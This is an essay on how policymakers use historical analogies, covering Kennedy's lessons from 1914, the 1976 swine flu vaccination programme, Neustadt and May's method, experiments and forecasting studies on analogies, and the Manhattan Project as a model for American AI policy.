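Kennedy took from 1914 the idea that governments can lose control of a crisis through routine orders and misjudgements of each other. On 22 October he asked for new instructions telling the missile crews in Turkey not to fire without his authority, even if the Soviets attacked them. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, said that standing orders already covered this. Kennedy replied that he didn't think they should accept the Chiefs' word on it. When a Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba on 27 October and killed the pilot, he put off the retaliation that ExComm had already agreed on.

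Tuchman's account may have been wrong. The German historian Fritz Fischer had argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a European war, and if so, 1914 was much less of an accident than Kennedy believed. But his precautions did not depend heavily on the comparison. Sending another message to the missile crews had almost no downside, and he could still retaliate for the plane a day later. The officials who thought about 1918 in the spring of 1976 were proposing something much harder to reverse.

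### How 1918 led to a vaccination programme

In January 1976 a respiratory disease spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. On 4 February Private David Lewis left his sick bed for a five-mile night march, collapsed and died. Laboratories found that he and several others had a type of influenza normally seen in pigs and related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no spread beyond the base.

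*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for Joseph Califano, President Carter's health secretary, reconstructs what followed. On 10 March an expert committee met in Atlanta under David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC). According to the chapter *Sencer Decides*, most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a figure aloud. They did not expect a repeat of 1918, because antibiotics would hold down the death rate, but they could not be certain the disease would be mild.

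Reuel Stallones, a public health dean from Texas, summed up the argument. A new strain was passing from person to person, every earlier new strain had led to a pandemic, and for the first time there was both the knowledge and the time to vaccinate everyone. "If we believe in preventive medicine", he concluded, "we have no choice."

His second point was the weakest. The committee had good records of only three pandemics (1918, 1957 and 1968), and nobody isolated a human influenza virus until the 1930s. Laboratories found the 1957 and 1968 strains because those strains were already making many people ill. If other new strains had infected a few hundred people and died out, probably no one would have noticed.

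As the proposal moved up through the government, officials left out the doubts. In a memorandum of 13 March, Sencer listed as a fact that the virus was related to one that had killed 450,000 Americans. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the evidence pointed to a return of the 1918 virus, which was projected to kill a million Americans. *Cooper Endorses*, another chapter of the 1978 study, reprints the note. Applying the 1918 death rate to a population twice as large, with no allowance for antibiotics, gives about a million deaths. In a memorandum of 23 March, an official at the White House (1976) passed on the same projection. President Ford announced the programme the next day, after meeting leading scientists. In his message to Congress, which the White House (1976) released on 25 March, he recalled the 548,000 Americans who had died in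 the pandemic of 1918 and 1919.

Sencer later denied that the CDC had started the comparison with 1918. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and J. Donald Millar, who had run the programme at the CDC, recall that the agency's presentation deliberately played down 1918 and stressed the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. They blame a member of Mathews's staff for the comparison. But Sencer's own memorandum lists the deaths of 1918 second among its facts, which counts against his denial. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, describes 1918 as looming large over the decision. However, according to the *Swine Flu Chronology January 1976–March 1977*, the CDC's assistant director, Bruce Dull, told a public meeting on 1 July that parallels with 1918 were inappropriate.

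Vaccinations began on 1 October, and about 45 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Epidemiologists later counted 532 cases among the vaccinated and estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2003 that the evidence favoured a causal link, though Sencer and Millar still called the link unclear in 2006. The epidemic never came, and Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

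### Making a vaccine and using it

Buying the vaccine was easier to defend than this outcome suggests, even for someone who did not expect another pandemic like that of 1918. If the chance of a pandemic was only 2 per cent, and it would have killed 100,000 Americans, roughly as many as in 1968, the expected loss was 2,000 lives, against a programme cost that Sencer put at $134 million.

Injecting people before the virus reappeared was a separate decision. On 10 March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, asked the committee how far the disease and the preparations would have to progress before it stopped preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpiled the doses instead. Nobody answered. Alexander was mild and had a reputation for caution, and Sencer, who was chairing the meeting, did not encourage him to say more.

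Sencer wanted to move early because the vaccine took two weeks to work, while the virus made people ill within days and could travel by air. Some state officials who doubted the programme said later that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated everyone within two months of a new outbreak. This was optimistic, since vaccinating 213 million people at that autumn's pace would have taken about 47 weeks, though far more people would have come forward if their neighbours had been ill.

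Neustadt and Fineberg argue in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, that Sencer's two-week deadline applied only to ordering the eggs in which manufacturers grew the virus. Vaccination could have waited for a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. When a new H1N1 virus spread around the world in 2009, the American government separated the two decisions, ordering vaccine in May and leaving open whether to use it. Most doses still arrived after infections had peaked, mainly because the virus grew slowly in eggs.

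### The questions in order

*Thinking in Time* draws a routine from episodes like these. Field Grade Leader's guide to the book for military planners, also titled *Thinking in Time*, gives the main steps in order. The first is to separate what is known about the present from what is unclear and what people only presume, so that they define the problem before discussing what to do about it.

Next, the official lists how each analogy that has come up resembles the present and how it differs. Neustadt and May thought that doing this in 1950 might have stopped Truman from invading North Korea. According to The New York Review of Books, the list would have shown him that the League of Nations had failed in the 1930s to restore borders, whereas he was about to erase the border between North and South Korea.

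The third step comes from Avram Goldberg, who ran a chain of grocery stores. He asked managers to tell him the story instead of asking what the problem was. Officials should draw a timeline back to the earliest date that seems to matter, then ask who did what, where, how and why.

Carter's officials skipped this step in the summer of 1979, when they learned of a Soviet brigade in Cuba. Many of them took it for a new challenge, and Senator Frank Church demanded its withdrawal while the Senate was considering SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. The brigade had almost certainly been there since 1962. Kennedy had asked the Soviets to remove their troops, they had refused, and he had let the matter drop. Rusk and McNamara could have explained this, but no one asked them. The dispute delayed the Senate for months, and Carter gave up on the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan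 in December.

The last step is to ask Alexander's question, which is what new fact would change the plan, and to what. Neustadt and May also wanted officials to press experts for odds. If two experts give different odds, each has to explain why, and a non-specialist minister can then hear what they are assuming.

The committee could have filled in a sheet like this on 10 March 1976:

| Step | Entry |
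|---|---|
| Known | The virus passed between more than 200 recruits and one died. People under 50 lack antibodies. Searches have found no spread outside Fort Dix. |
| Unclear | Whether the virus is spreading unseen, whether it will return in the autumn, how severe it would be. |
| Presumed | A new strain always brings a pandemic. One dose protects everyone. States can vaccinate 213 million people in three months. Insurers will cover the manufacturers. |
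| 1918: likenesses | Related virus, outbreak in an army camp, few people with immunity. |
| 1918: differences | Antibiotics, time to make a vaccine, no armies crossing the oceans. |
| 1957 and 1968: likenesses | New strain, modern medicine. |
| 1957 and 1968: differences | Those strains were already spreading widely abroad when Americans identified them. |
| The story | The virus seemed mild when last seen in people in the 1920s. Vaccine came too late in 1957 and 1968, so officials are eager to be early this time. |
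| What would change the plan | A second outbreak: start vaccinating. None by the autumn: keep the doses in storage. |

The most useful entry is probably the difference from 1957 and 1968, because it suggests that the Fort Dix outbreak might not have been the start of a pandemic. People who compare the outbreak only with 1918 could easily miss that possibility.

Several of the presumptions had failed by the summer. Field trials in June produced no acceptable dose for children and young adults. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers from 1 July, and Congress had to pass a law before vaccination could start. If officials had written these presumptions down, they would have had an obvious occasion to reconsider the plan. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that Ford had no such occasion, because he had announced the programme in March without conditions.

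### Teaching the method, and the applied history movement

Neustadt and May taught the procedure at Harvard to legislators, ambassadors and military officers. Field Grade Leader compares its first step with the part of US Army planning where staff separate facts from assumptions.

In the Belfer Center's 2016 *Applied History Manifesto*, the political scientist Graham Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson defined applied history as the explicit attempt to illuminate present choices by analysing precedents and analogues. They tried to make this work permanent by asking the next president to set up a council of historical advisers. They also publicised an exercise of May's, in which a person writes the analogy at the top of a page, draws a line down the middle, and lists similarities on one side and differences on the other. Anyone who can't find three of each is advised to consult a historian.

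Their main addition to the method was a wider search for precedents. They collected 50 earlier groups that resembled the Islamic State in brutality and fanaticism, including the Bolsheviks, where they thought the Obama administration was relying on one comparison with al-Qaeda. (Comparison with many cases has its own literature, covered in the next section.)

No president has created the council, but the network has grown. At a 2026 event run by the Hoover Institution and the Belfer Center, Allison counted more than 600 members at over 70 institutions. He also said the field still needed a basic toolbox of teachable skills, which Neustadt and May had tried to provide forty years earlier.

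### Does it work?

Nobody appears to have tested the procedure by giving it to some officials and not to others, then comparing their decisions. Most of the evidence is cases that Neustadt and May picked themselves. The political scientist Margaret Jane Wyszomirski, whose 1987 review Garzon summarises, complained that they did not compare these cases systematically.

Ferguson offers a different kind of evidence, his consulting firm's forecasting record. He told the 2026 meeting that the firm, Greenmantle, scores its predictions every year and aims to get between 66 and 75 per cent right. In December 2021 it forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it wrongly expected an American recession in 2023. Most historians don't score their predictions at all. But the firm's reports are private, and a success rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were. The firm also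 uses data and inside information, so its record can't show how much the analogies contributed.

A more basic objection is that listing similarities does not show which ones matter. Allison once compared the United States and China with the European powers of 1914 and found seven similarities and seven differences. He concluded that war was unlikely but more likely than he had thought. That conclusion does not follow from the list, so he must have weighed the items by some other means.

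Neustadt and May answer that Alexander's question helps with the weighing, because people have to state which causes they think experience has confirmed. If a committee member says that a second outbreak would change everything, the others can ask why the first one hasn't settled the matter. Their questions can help expose a causal belief, but judging whether it is true takes knowledge from outside the list. The manifesto's best example, the American central banker Ben Bernanke, had that knowledge when the financial crisis came in 2008. He had spent years studying how bank failures deepened the Depression of the 1930s, so he knew which features of the Depression to look for.

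Busy officials may not do the exercise at all. John Bew, a historian who advised four British prime ministers, described giving historical advice on a plane, or in a whisper before a minister went into a debate. When he asked the Ministry of Defence for its 1997 review while working on a national security strategy, staff took about six weeks to find a copy in a basement. Neustadt and May had allowed for such constraints by asking for little time. The New York Review of Books estimates that they expected no more of a leader's time than the television news or morning exercises take, and adds that they may have asked for too little.

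Lack of time doesn't explain what happened in 1976, though, because the committee talked for hours and Alexander's question needed only a few minutes. Sencer did not want to discuss stockpiling, and the experts thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a guess. Two weeks later Ford's budget staff gave him a list of uncertainties about the programme, and the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, quickly dismissed it. Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that the person making the decision has to insist on detailed answers, because nobody else will. The procedure is therefore least likely to help a leader who has already made up his mind.

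The choice of cases also raises the problem of hindsight. If swine flu had killed 100,000 people that winter, historians might now praise Sencer for his courage. Neustadt and May can reply that they did not judge procedure only by results, since they approved of Truman's decision to defend South Korea but criticised how he reached it. Neustadt and Fineberg also argued that a trigger would have served the country well even if the virus had returned, though they admitted they had the benefit of hindsight.

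This reply works less well for Cuba. In 1992 Americans learned that the Soviet force there in 1962 had battlefield nuclear weapons. The force also had more than 40,000 men, several times the CIA's estimate. An invasion, which ExComm was still considering on the last weekend of the crisis, might have started a nuclear war that none of its members had foreseen. Kennedy's questions gave him reasons to wait, but waiting was so wise partly because of the battlefield nuclear weapons, which he did not know were there.

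## What experiments and forecasting tests show

Kennedy's advisers differed in age, office and temperament as well as in the analogies they used, so historians can't isolate the analogies' effect. Experimenters can come closer by giving two groups the same account of a crisis, adding a reminder of the past to one version, and comparing the advice each group gives. Other researchers have tested whether forecasts based on analogies are accurate.

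### Irrelevant reminders

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich published the best-known of these experiments in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 42 political science students what the United States should do about an invented crisis, in which a large, aggressive country threatened a small democratic one. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall. These details had no bearing on whether intervention would work, but students who read the version recalling the Second World War recommended a more forceful response than those who read the one recalling Vietnam.

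Gilovich got similar results from people working in their own field. He had 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional who played the same position.

The name of a meeting hall is a purely superficial similarity, so the experiment supports Jervis's suspicion that people choose their source cases for poor reasons. But it divided only 42 students between versions of a crisis. Clear results from small samples often exaggerate the true effect, and later studies with hundreds of participants have found weaker effects.

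### Casting the Gulf crisis

After choosing a historical case, people must still decide which present actors correspond to which past ones. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the bombing of Iraq began, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler (*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, 1992). The students then had to name the best match from the Second World War for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush.

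A third of the students could not find a match for Bush, the United States or both. Spellman and Holyoak concentrated on the 42 whose answers showed a basic knowledge of the Second World War and fitted the main alternatives. Of these, 21 matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with its wartime self, 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain, and only eight mixed the two. The choice also affected how students matched other countries. Those who matched the United States with itself often matched Saudi Arabia with Britain, but none of those who had already matched the United States with Britain did so, and most of them matched Saudi Arabia with France.

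Comparing Saddam to Hitler could support different policies depending on whether Bush is cast as Churchill or Roosevelt. Britain fought Germany from the start of the war, while the United States sent weapons and stayed out until Japan attacked it. A person who thinks of Bush as Roosevelt could argue for arming the Saudis and waiting, though the study did not ask the students about policy.

In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war. All four were accurate, but they stressed different people and countries. After the history that emphasised Roosevelt and American supplies, 11 students chose Roosevelt and wartime America, and only one chose Churchill and Britain. After the one that emphasised Churchill and Britain, 11 chose Churchill and Britain, and two chose Roosevelt and wartime America. The other two histories were meant to make readers pair Roosevelt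 with Britain or Churchill with America, but they mostly failed because readers kept each leader with his own country. A speaker can therefore change the roles in an analogy without saying anything false, but only within limits.

Spellman and Holyoak also note that in earlier laboratory work, people tended to recall past cases because of surface similarities to the present problem. Once they had a case to consider, they were fairly good at comparing its causes with those of the present problem. If officials do the same, the best time to intervene is before they settle on a case.

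### Do lessons change predictions?

Gilovich's students judged an imaginary crisis and knew only what they were told about it. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) used real disputes in four experiments with 1,282 participants, mostly from Belgium and Britain.

In the first two experiments, some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, and the others read that appeasement at Munich had. Everyone then read an invented newspaper article about the nuclear agreement with Iran, which portrayed the Americans as either uncompromising or conciliatory. Participants then estimated the chances, adding up to 100 per cent, of three things Iran might do within five years, including keeping to civilian nuclear power and pursuing a military programme. If they were reasoning by analogy, those who had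 read about Munich should have been more pessimistic when the Americans were conciliatory, and those who had read about Versailles should have been more pessimistic when the Americans were uncompromising.

In studies of 132 Belgian students in 2015 and 392 British adults in 2016, reading about Munich did not make participants more likely overall to predict what its lesson implied. This effect did appear among Belgians who said they knew little about Iran and the news, and more weakly among similar Britons. Well-informed Britons who had read about Munich tended to predict the opposite.

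The third experiment concerned Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State. Some of the 361 participants read that American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others read that the strikes had prevented something worse. Ghilani and colleagues report that the first group expected less of the Italian campaign. However, the unadjusted averages in their table show the opposite, with the first group at about −5 and the second at −13 on a scale from −100 to 100. They adjusted for participants' prior views, but those views were too similar in the two groups for the adjustment to explain the reversal. Someone probably swapped two labels, in either the table or the analysis.

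The last experiment found no effect. Its 397 participants read that a referendum had played either a major or a minor part in causing the war in Kosovo, then predicted what would follow Catalonia's 2017 independence referendum.

Across all four experiments, the lesson shifted predictions by 0.08 of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Among less informed participants the shift was 0.24, which is still small. That figure depends on the third experiment, whose table and text disagree. If the table is right, the effect nearly disappears.

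These results count against the idea that a reminder of Munich easily changes what people expect. They are weaker evidence about officials, as Ghilani and colleagues recognise, because policymakers know a lot about current affairs and use analogies anyway. The experiments also gave people a few paragraphs about events that most of them had not lived through, and reading cannot reproduce a memory like Dean Rusk's of China entering the Korean War.

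### Do analogies win support?

Most recent experiments study how analogies are used to justify policies. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024) reports three surveys of 4,444 Americans about imaginary crises set in 2030. In one, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response. In another, China builds a military base in Panama and the president orders a naval blockade. Within each crisis, every participant read about the same decision, but in some versions the president defended it by citing Munich or the Cuban missile crisis, and in others he gave no reason. Participants then said whether he had chosen the best strategy.

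On average, an analogy raised the share who thought so by 7.4 percentage points. A comparison with the Bosnian war also helped a president who was sending troops to protect the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. Comparisons with the Vietnam War and the Philippine–American War had no clear effect when the president bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Blair and colleagues suggest this was because those wars give reasons not to overthrow Iran's government, which the president had already decided not to do, rather than reasons to bomb.

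Analogies had their largest effect on people's opinion of the president. They increased the share who saw him as competent, intelligent and knowledgeable about history by 14.2 points, and the share who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 points.

The third survey added stronger comparisons, since a president who gives no reason is a weak baseline. A president who invoked Munich did better than one who said he was following his gut, but no better than one who cited experts at the State and Defense Departments. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), the published version of the research, adds that other kinds of justification work through similar mechanisms.

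This bears on the dispute over why leaders use analogies. If Munich persuades the public no better than a reference to expert advice, leaders who only want to sell a policy could just as well cite experts. Blair and colleagues suggest that Munich may be popular because analogies help leaders make up their own minds, as Khong argued, or because leaders overestimate how persuasive analogies are.

Real speeches have been less persuasive than imaginary ones. After Russia's invasion in 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky adapted his appeals to each country's past, citing the Second World War to the British, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September to Americans, and the Holocaust to Germans and Israelis. For *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025) showed excerpts to people in all four countries. The excerpts stirred the intended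 emotions everywhere but raised support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people already thought their government was doing too little. Blair and colleagues describe a similar limit in Chile, where comparing police violence with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it.

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Someone may think better of a leader who knows some history but not change their mind about sending weapons. Americans in 2030 also have no settled opinion about an imaginary base in Panama, whereas most people who heard Zelensky had already read a lot about the war.

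### Forecasting from several analogies

None of these experiments tests whether the past is a good guide to what happens next, but other studies suggest that experts need help with forecasting. In a 1999 study, Tetlock found that 20 specialists did no better than chance at forecasting the outcomes of foreign policy conflicts. Experts' confidence is also a poor indicator of their accuracy. In related research on experts forecasting conflicts, 28 per cent of 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 per cent of 35 low-confidence ones, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

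*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) proposed a way to use experts' knowledge of past cases without relying on their overall judgement. An administrator briefly describes the conflict, lists possible outcomes, and recruits experts who are likely to know of similar conflicts. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, lists how each resembles the conflict and differs from it, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also records which listed outcome is closest to what happened in each analogy. The administrator then applies a rule chosen in advance, such as using the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

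One expert, asked about a hostile bid for a telecommunications company, thought of a bank takeover (rated 8 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had ended much like option C, in which the bid succeeds at about the price offered, so the forecast was C. Neustadt and May also had officials list likenesses and differences, but let the officials decide what the lists implied.

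Green and Armstrong tried the method on eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already ended. They compared 97 forecasts made this way with 106 from experts using unaided judgement. The table gives the percentage that were correct.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecommunications company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
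| Professional players threatening to strike | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two states' dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Structured analogies did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts, though they were still wrong more often than right. The dispute over the dam, the only one between states, accounts for a good part of the advantage. Without it, average accuracy would be 39 per cent for structured analogies and 29 per cent for unaided judgement.

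Experts who thought of two or more analogies were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those who thought of one. When they also had direct experience of the closest analogy, they were right 60 per cent of the time, though this figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Neither years of work in conflict management nor discussing the problem with colleagues improved accuracy. In 22 cases, an expert made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. A quarter of those forecasts were right, whereas applying the rule to the same analogies would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

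Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, so the people who could think of analogies may just have been better forecasters. But some experts assigned to the analogy method could think of none and used unaided judgement instead, and they did slightly better than the others who used it, which counts against this explanation. Experts who can recall several similar conflicts may also know more than those who recall one, and the study can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the benefit of listing more analogies.

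Analogies may not be the best method even for these problems. INFORMS reports that in an earlier study by Green, having people act out the parties' roles reduced forecasting error by 47 per cent. Structured analogies reduced it by 21 per cent relative to unaided judgement.

### From one case to ten

A reference class is a set of comparable past cases whose outcomes give a starting estimate for a new one. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. The team predicted that its proposal would take between 18 and 30 months, but the project took eight years. After the team made its predictions, Kahneman asked an experienced member how similar teams had done. The man answered that about 40 per cent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years, but he had not used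 this information in his own prediction.

Suppose a rival state moves a large army to a disputed border. The defence minister remembers a build-up that ended in invasion and is almost certain that this one will too. An analyst searches the records of the last fifty years and finds ten build-ups of similar size on disputed borders, three of which ended in invasion. (These figures are invented.) The analyst therefore starts with an estimate of 30 per cent. The minister's case is one of the ten, and the analyst can raise or lower the estimate for anything unusual about the present.

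With only ten cases, the true rate of invasion could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, even if the cases were a random sample of such build-ups. Planners estimating the cost of a railway can compare it with hundreds of finished projects, but someone estimating the risk of war between two nuclear powers has only a handful of crises to draw on, most of them involving the same two countries.

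The analyst also has to search the records, not just ask colleagues for examples, because memorable cases are often unusual. *The least likely of times* (2005) describes experiments in which people recalled a past event and then predicted how a similar one would make them feel. People asked for any example chose events as unusual as those chosen by people asked for an unusual one, but only the first group made extreme predictions. The experiments concerned personal feelings, not politics, but a minister is similarly more likely to remember an invasion than seven armies that went home without invading. The swine flu committee of 1976 had a similar problem, because it could not recall any new strains that had died out unnoticed.

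Deciding what belongs in the class is harder still. Suppose that in four of the ten build-ups the army also brought up field hospitals, and that all three invasions were among those four. If the rival has brought up field hospitals, this narrower class gives an estimate of 75 per cent. Another analyst might include every large exercise near a disputed border, find sixty cases with the same three invasions, and estimate 5 per cent. To choose between these figures, the minister needs to know whether an army that brings field hospitals is more likely to be planning an attack. That is a question about causal similarity, and counting only four cases can't fully answer it.

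Using more analogies doesn't always improve forecasts. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies their experts had supplied, and each was right only 39 or 40 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the rule that used each expert's closest match. This suggests that one close match can be more useful than several loose ones. It isn't strong evidence against reference classes, because the experts supplied cases they happened to remember, not a systematic sample.

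Some evidence suggests that reference classes help with political forecasts. In tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and colleagues gave some forecasters less than an hour of training, which included looking for comparable cases. The trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 per cent better on accuracy than untrained ones, though the training also covered other techniques. Most of the questions had definite answers within about a year, but lessons such as "concessions invite further aggression" concern longer periods, and people may disagree for decades about whether they held.

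## The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

Analysts have compared artificial intelligence with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over the others. American officials favour one version of it, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They conclude from it that a government can get a new technology before its enemies do if it concentrates enough money and talent on the problem.

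### What the wartime project was

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom only eight months earlier. The letter pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The mines were in the Sudetenland, which Germany had gained at Munich.

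Industrial-scale work began in 1942, when the US Army took over and gave command to General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. The aim was to build a bomb before Germany did. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices, and in its peak year took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. In mid-1944 it employed around 125,000 people. More than four-fifths of the money went on plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated the explosive form of uranium from the common one, and at Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where Robert Oppenheimer's physicists designed the bombs, cost about 4 per cent of the total.

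Private companies did much of the work. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plants and was the only customer. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, and Harry Truman got a full account only after he became president in April 1945. The project also had a clear test of success, which it passed on 16 July 1945, when a plutonium bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert. Three weeks later an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima.

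### What officials have proposed since 2024

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, according to The Washington Times (2024). MeriTalk reports that this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission also wanted multiyear government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI, which obliges American suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's.

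The priority rating copied an important part of the Manhattan Project. Groves obtained the wartime equivalent within days of his appointment, and without it he would have had to compete with shipyards and aircraft factories for steel and copper. The rating might achieve less today, because most of the best AI chips come from Taiwan. Tong pointed out in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. Congress does not appear to have set up the programme.

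In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge and called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but he announced no budget for it. That summer his department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, where companies could build data centres and power plants. During the original Manhattan Project, the army evicted farmers from the land at Oak Ridge in 1942 to build its own factory there.

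On 24 November 2025, President Donald Trump issued an order creating the Genesis Mission. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories, to create a computing platform where scientists can train AI models on federal research data and use them to test ideas and run experiments. It does not direct anyone to build AGI. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

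The Genesis Mission order provided no money. Zhang (2025), in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, counted the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times in it. A year later, about 15 agencies had committed a total of more than $5 billion, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and other help, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The first year's awards went to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

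Congress has been less keen. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft from November 2026 would limit Genesis work there to about $468 million. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was a decade-long endeavour and that lack of funding was limiting it. The Manhattan Project took less than three years from Groves's appointment to the bombing of Hiroshima, and its peak annual spending, as a share of GDP, would equal about $125 billion today.

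### The case for the comparison

The case for comparing AI to the Manhattan Project is that in 1942 the government could do things no company could, and that some of those things are needed again. Someone can accept this without thinking that an AI model is much like a bomb.

The Manhattan Project could pay for several methods at once without knowing which would work. Groves funded three ways of separating uranium and a plutonium programme. In July 1944 Los Alamos had to abandon its planned plutonium bomb design, and within weeks Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a much harder one. The government could also seize land and divert electricity, powers that would help in connecting large data centres to the grid.

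Security is another reason. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that the army contributed by building, guarding and supplying the places where the scientists worked, and could do so again. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a thief who gets into the right computer can take all of it. In June 2026, witnesses told a House committee that Chinese economic espionage was now aimed at AI (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

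The most serious argument concerns who decides whether to release a model. Gibbons compares an American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the position of Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who can release models that other people might use to make biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful here because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. A president at least has to win an election, and a public project could put releases under officials who answer to the president.

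But the Manhattan Project is a poor argument for public control. Congress voted most of the money without knowing what it was for, and a few men chose the targets in secret. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having sole authority even over nuclear weapons. Moving decisions about AI from a chief executive to a president would still let one person decide alone.

The recent proposals hardly attempt public control. The commission wanted to give contracts to private companies, and the Genesis order calls for clear policies on who will own the resulting inventions. Zhang complains that Washington has gone from owner to tenant, since the government controlled the patents in the 1940s and is now one of many customers for technology it does not own.

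### Did money and urgency produce the bomb?

The Manhattan Project had money, urgency and secrecy, and it succeeded, but its success alone doesn't show which of its features were responsible. Comparing it with other crash programmes, including some that failed, could help identify them.

In January 1971 President Nixon called for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" against cancer. Congress passed a law and provided a good deal of money, but American death rates from cancer kept rising for another twenty years. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. It produced some good research, but ordinary computers overtook its specialised machines. The Pentagon responded with its own programme, which spent about $1 billion over a decade without achieving machine intelligence. Other large efforts succeeded, including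 the Moon landings, which in their peak year took a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project's, and the Covid-19 vaccines of 2020.

The reference class is small and informal, so the pattern is only suggestive, but the programmes that worked had a clear goal and started from science that was already mostly in place. Martin and Halina stress both conditions in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. In 1942 physicists already knew the principles, and the remaining problems were mostly about making enough of the right material and setting it off. Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, add that the bomb depended on decades of open science and on physicists who had fled fascism for America. They argue that a government that copies the three-year rush but neglects basic research and immigration draws the wrong lesson.

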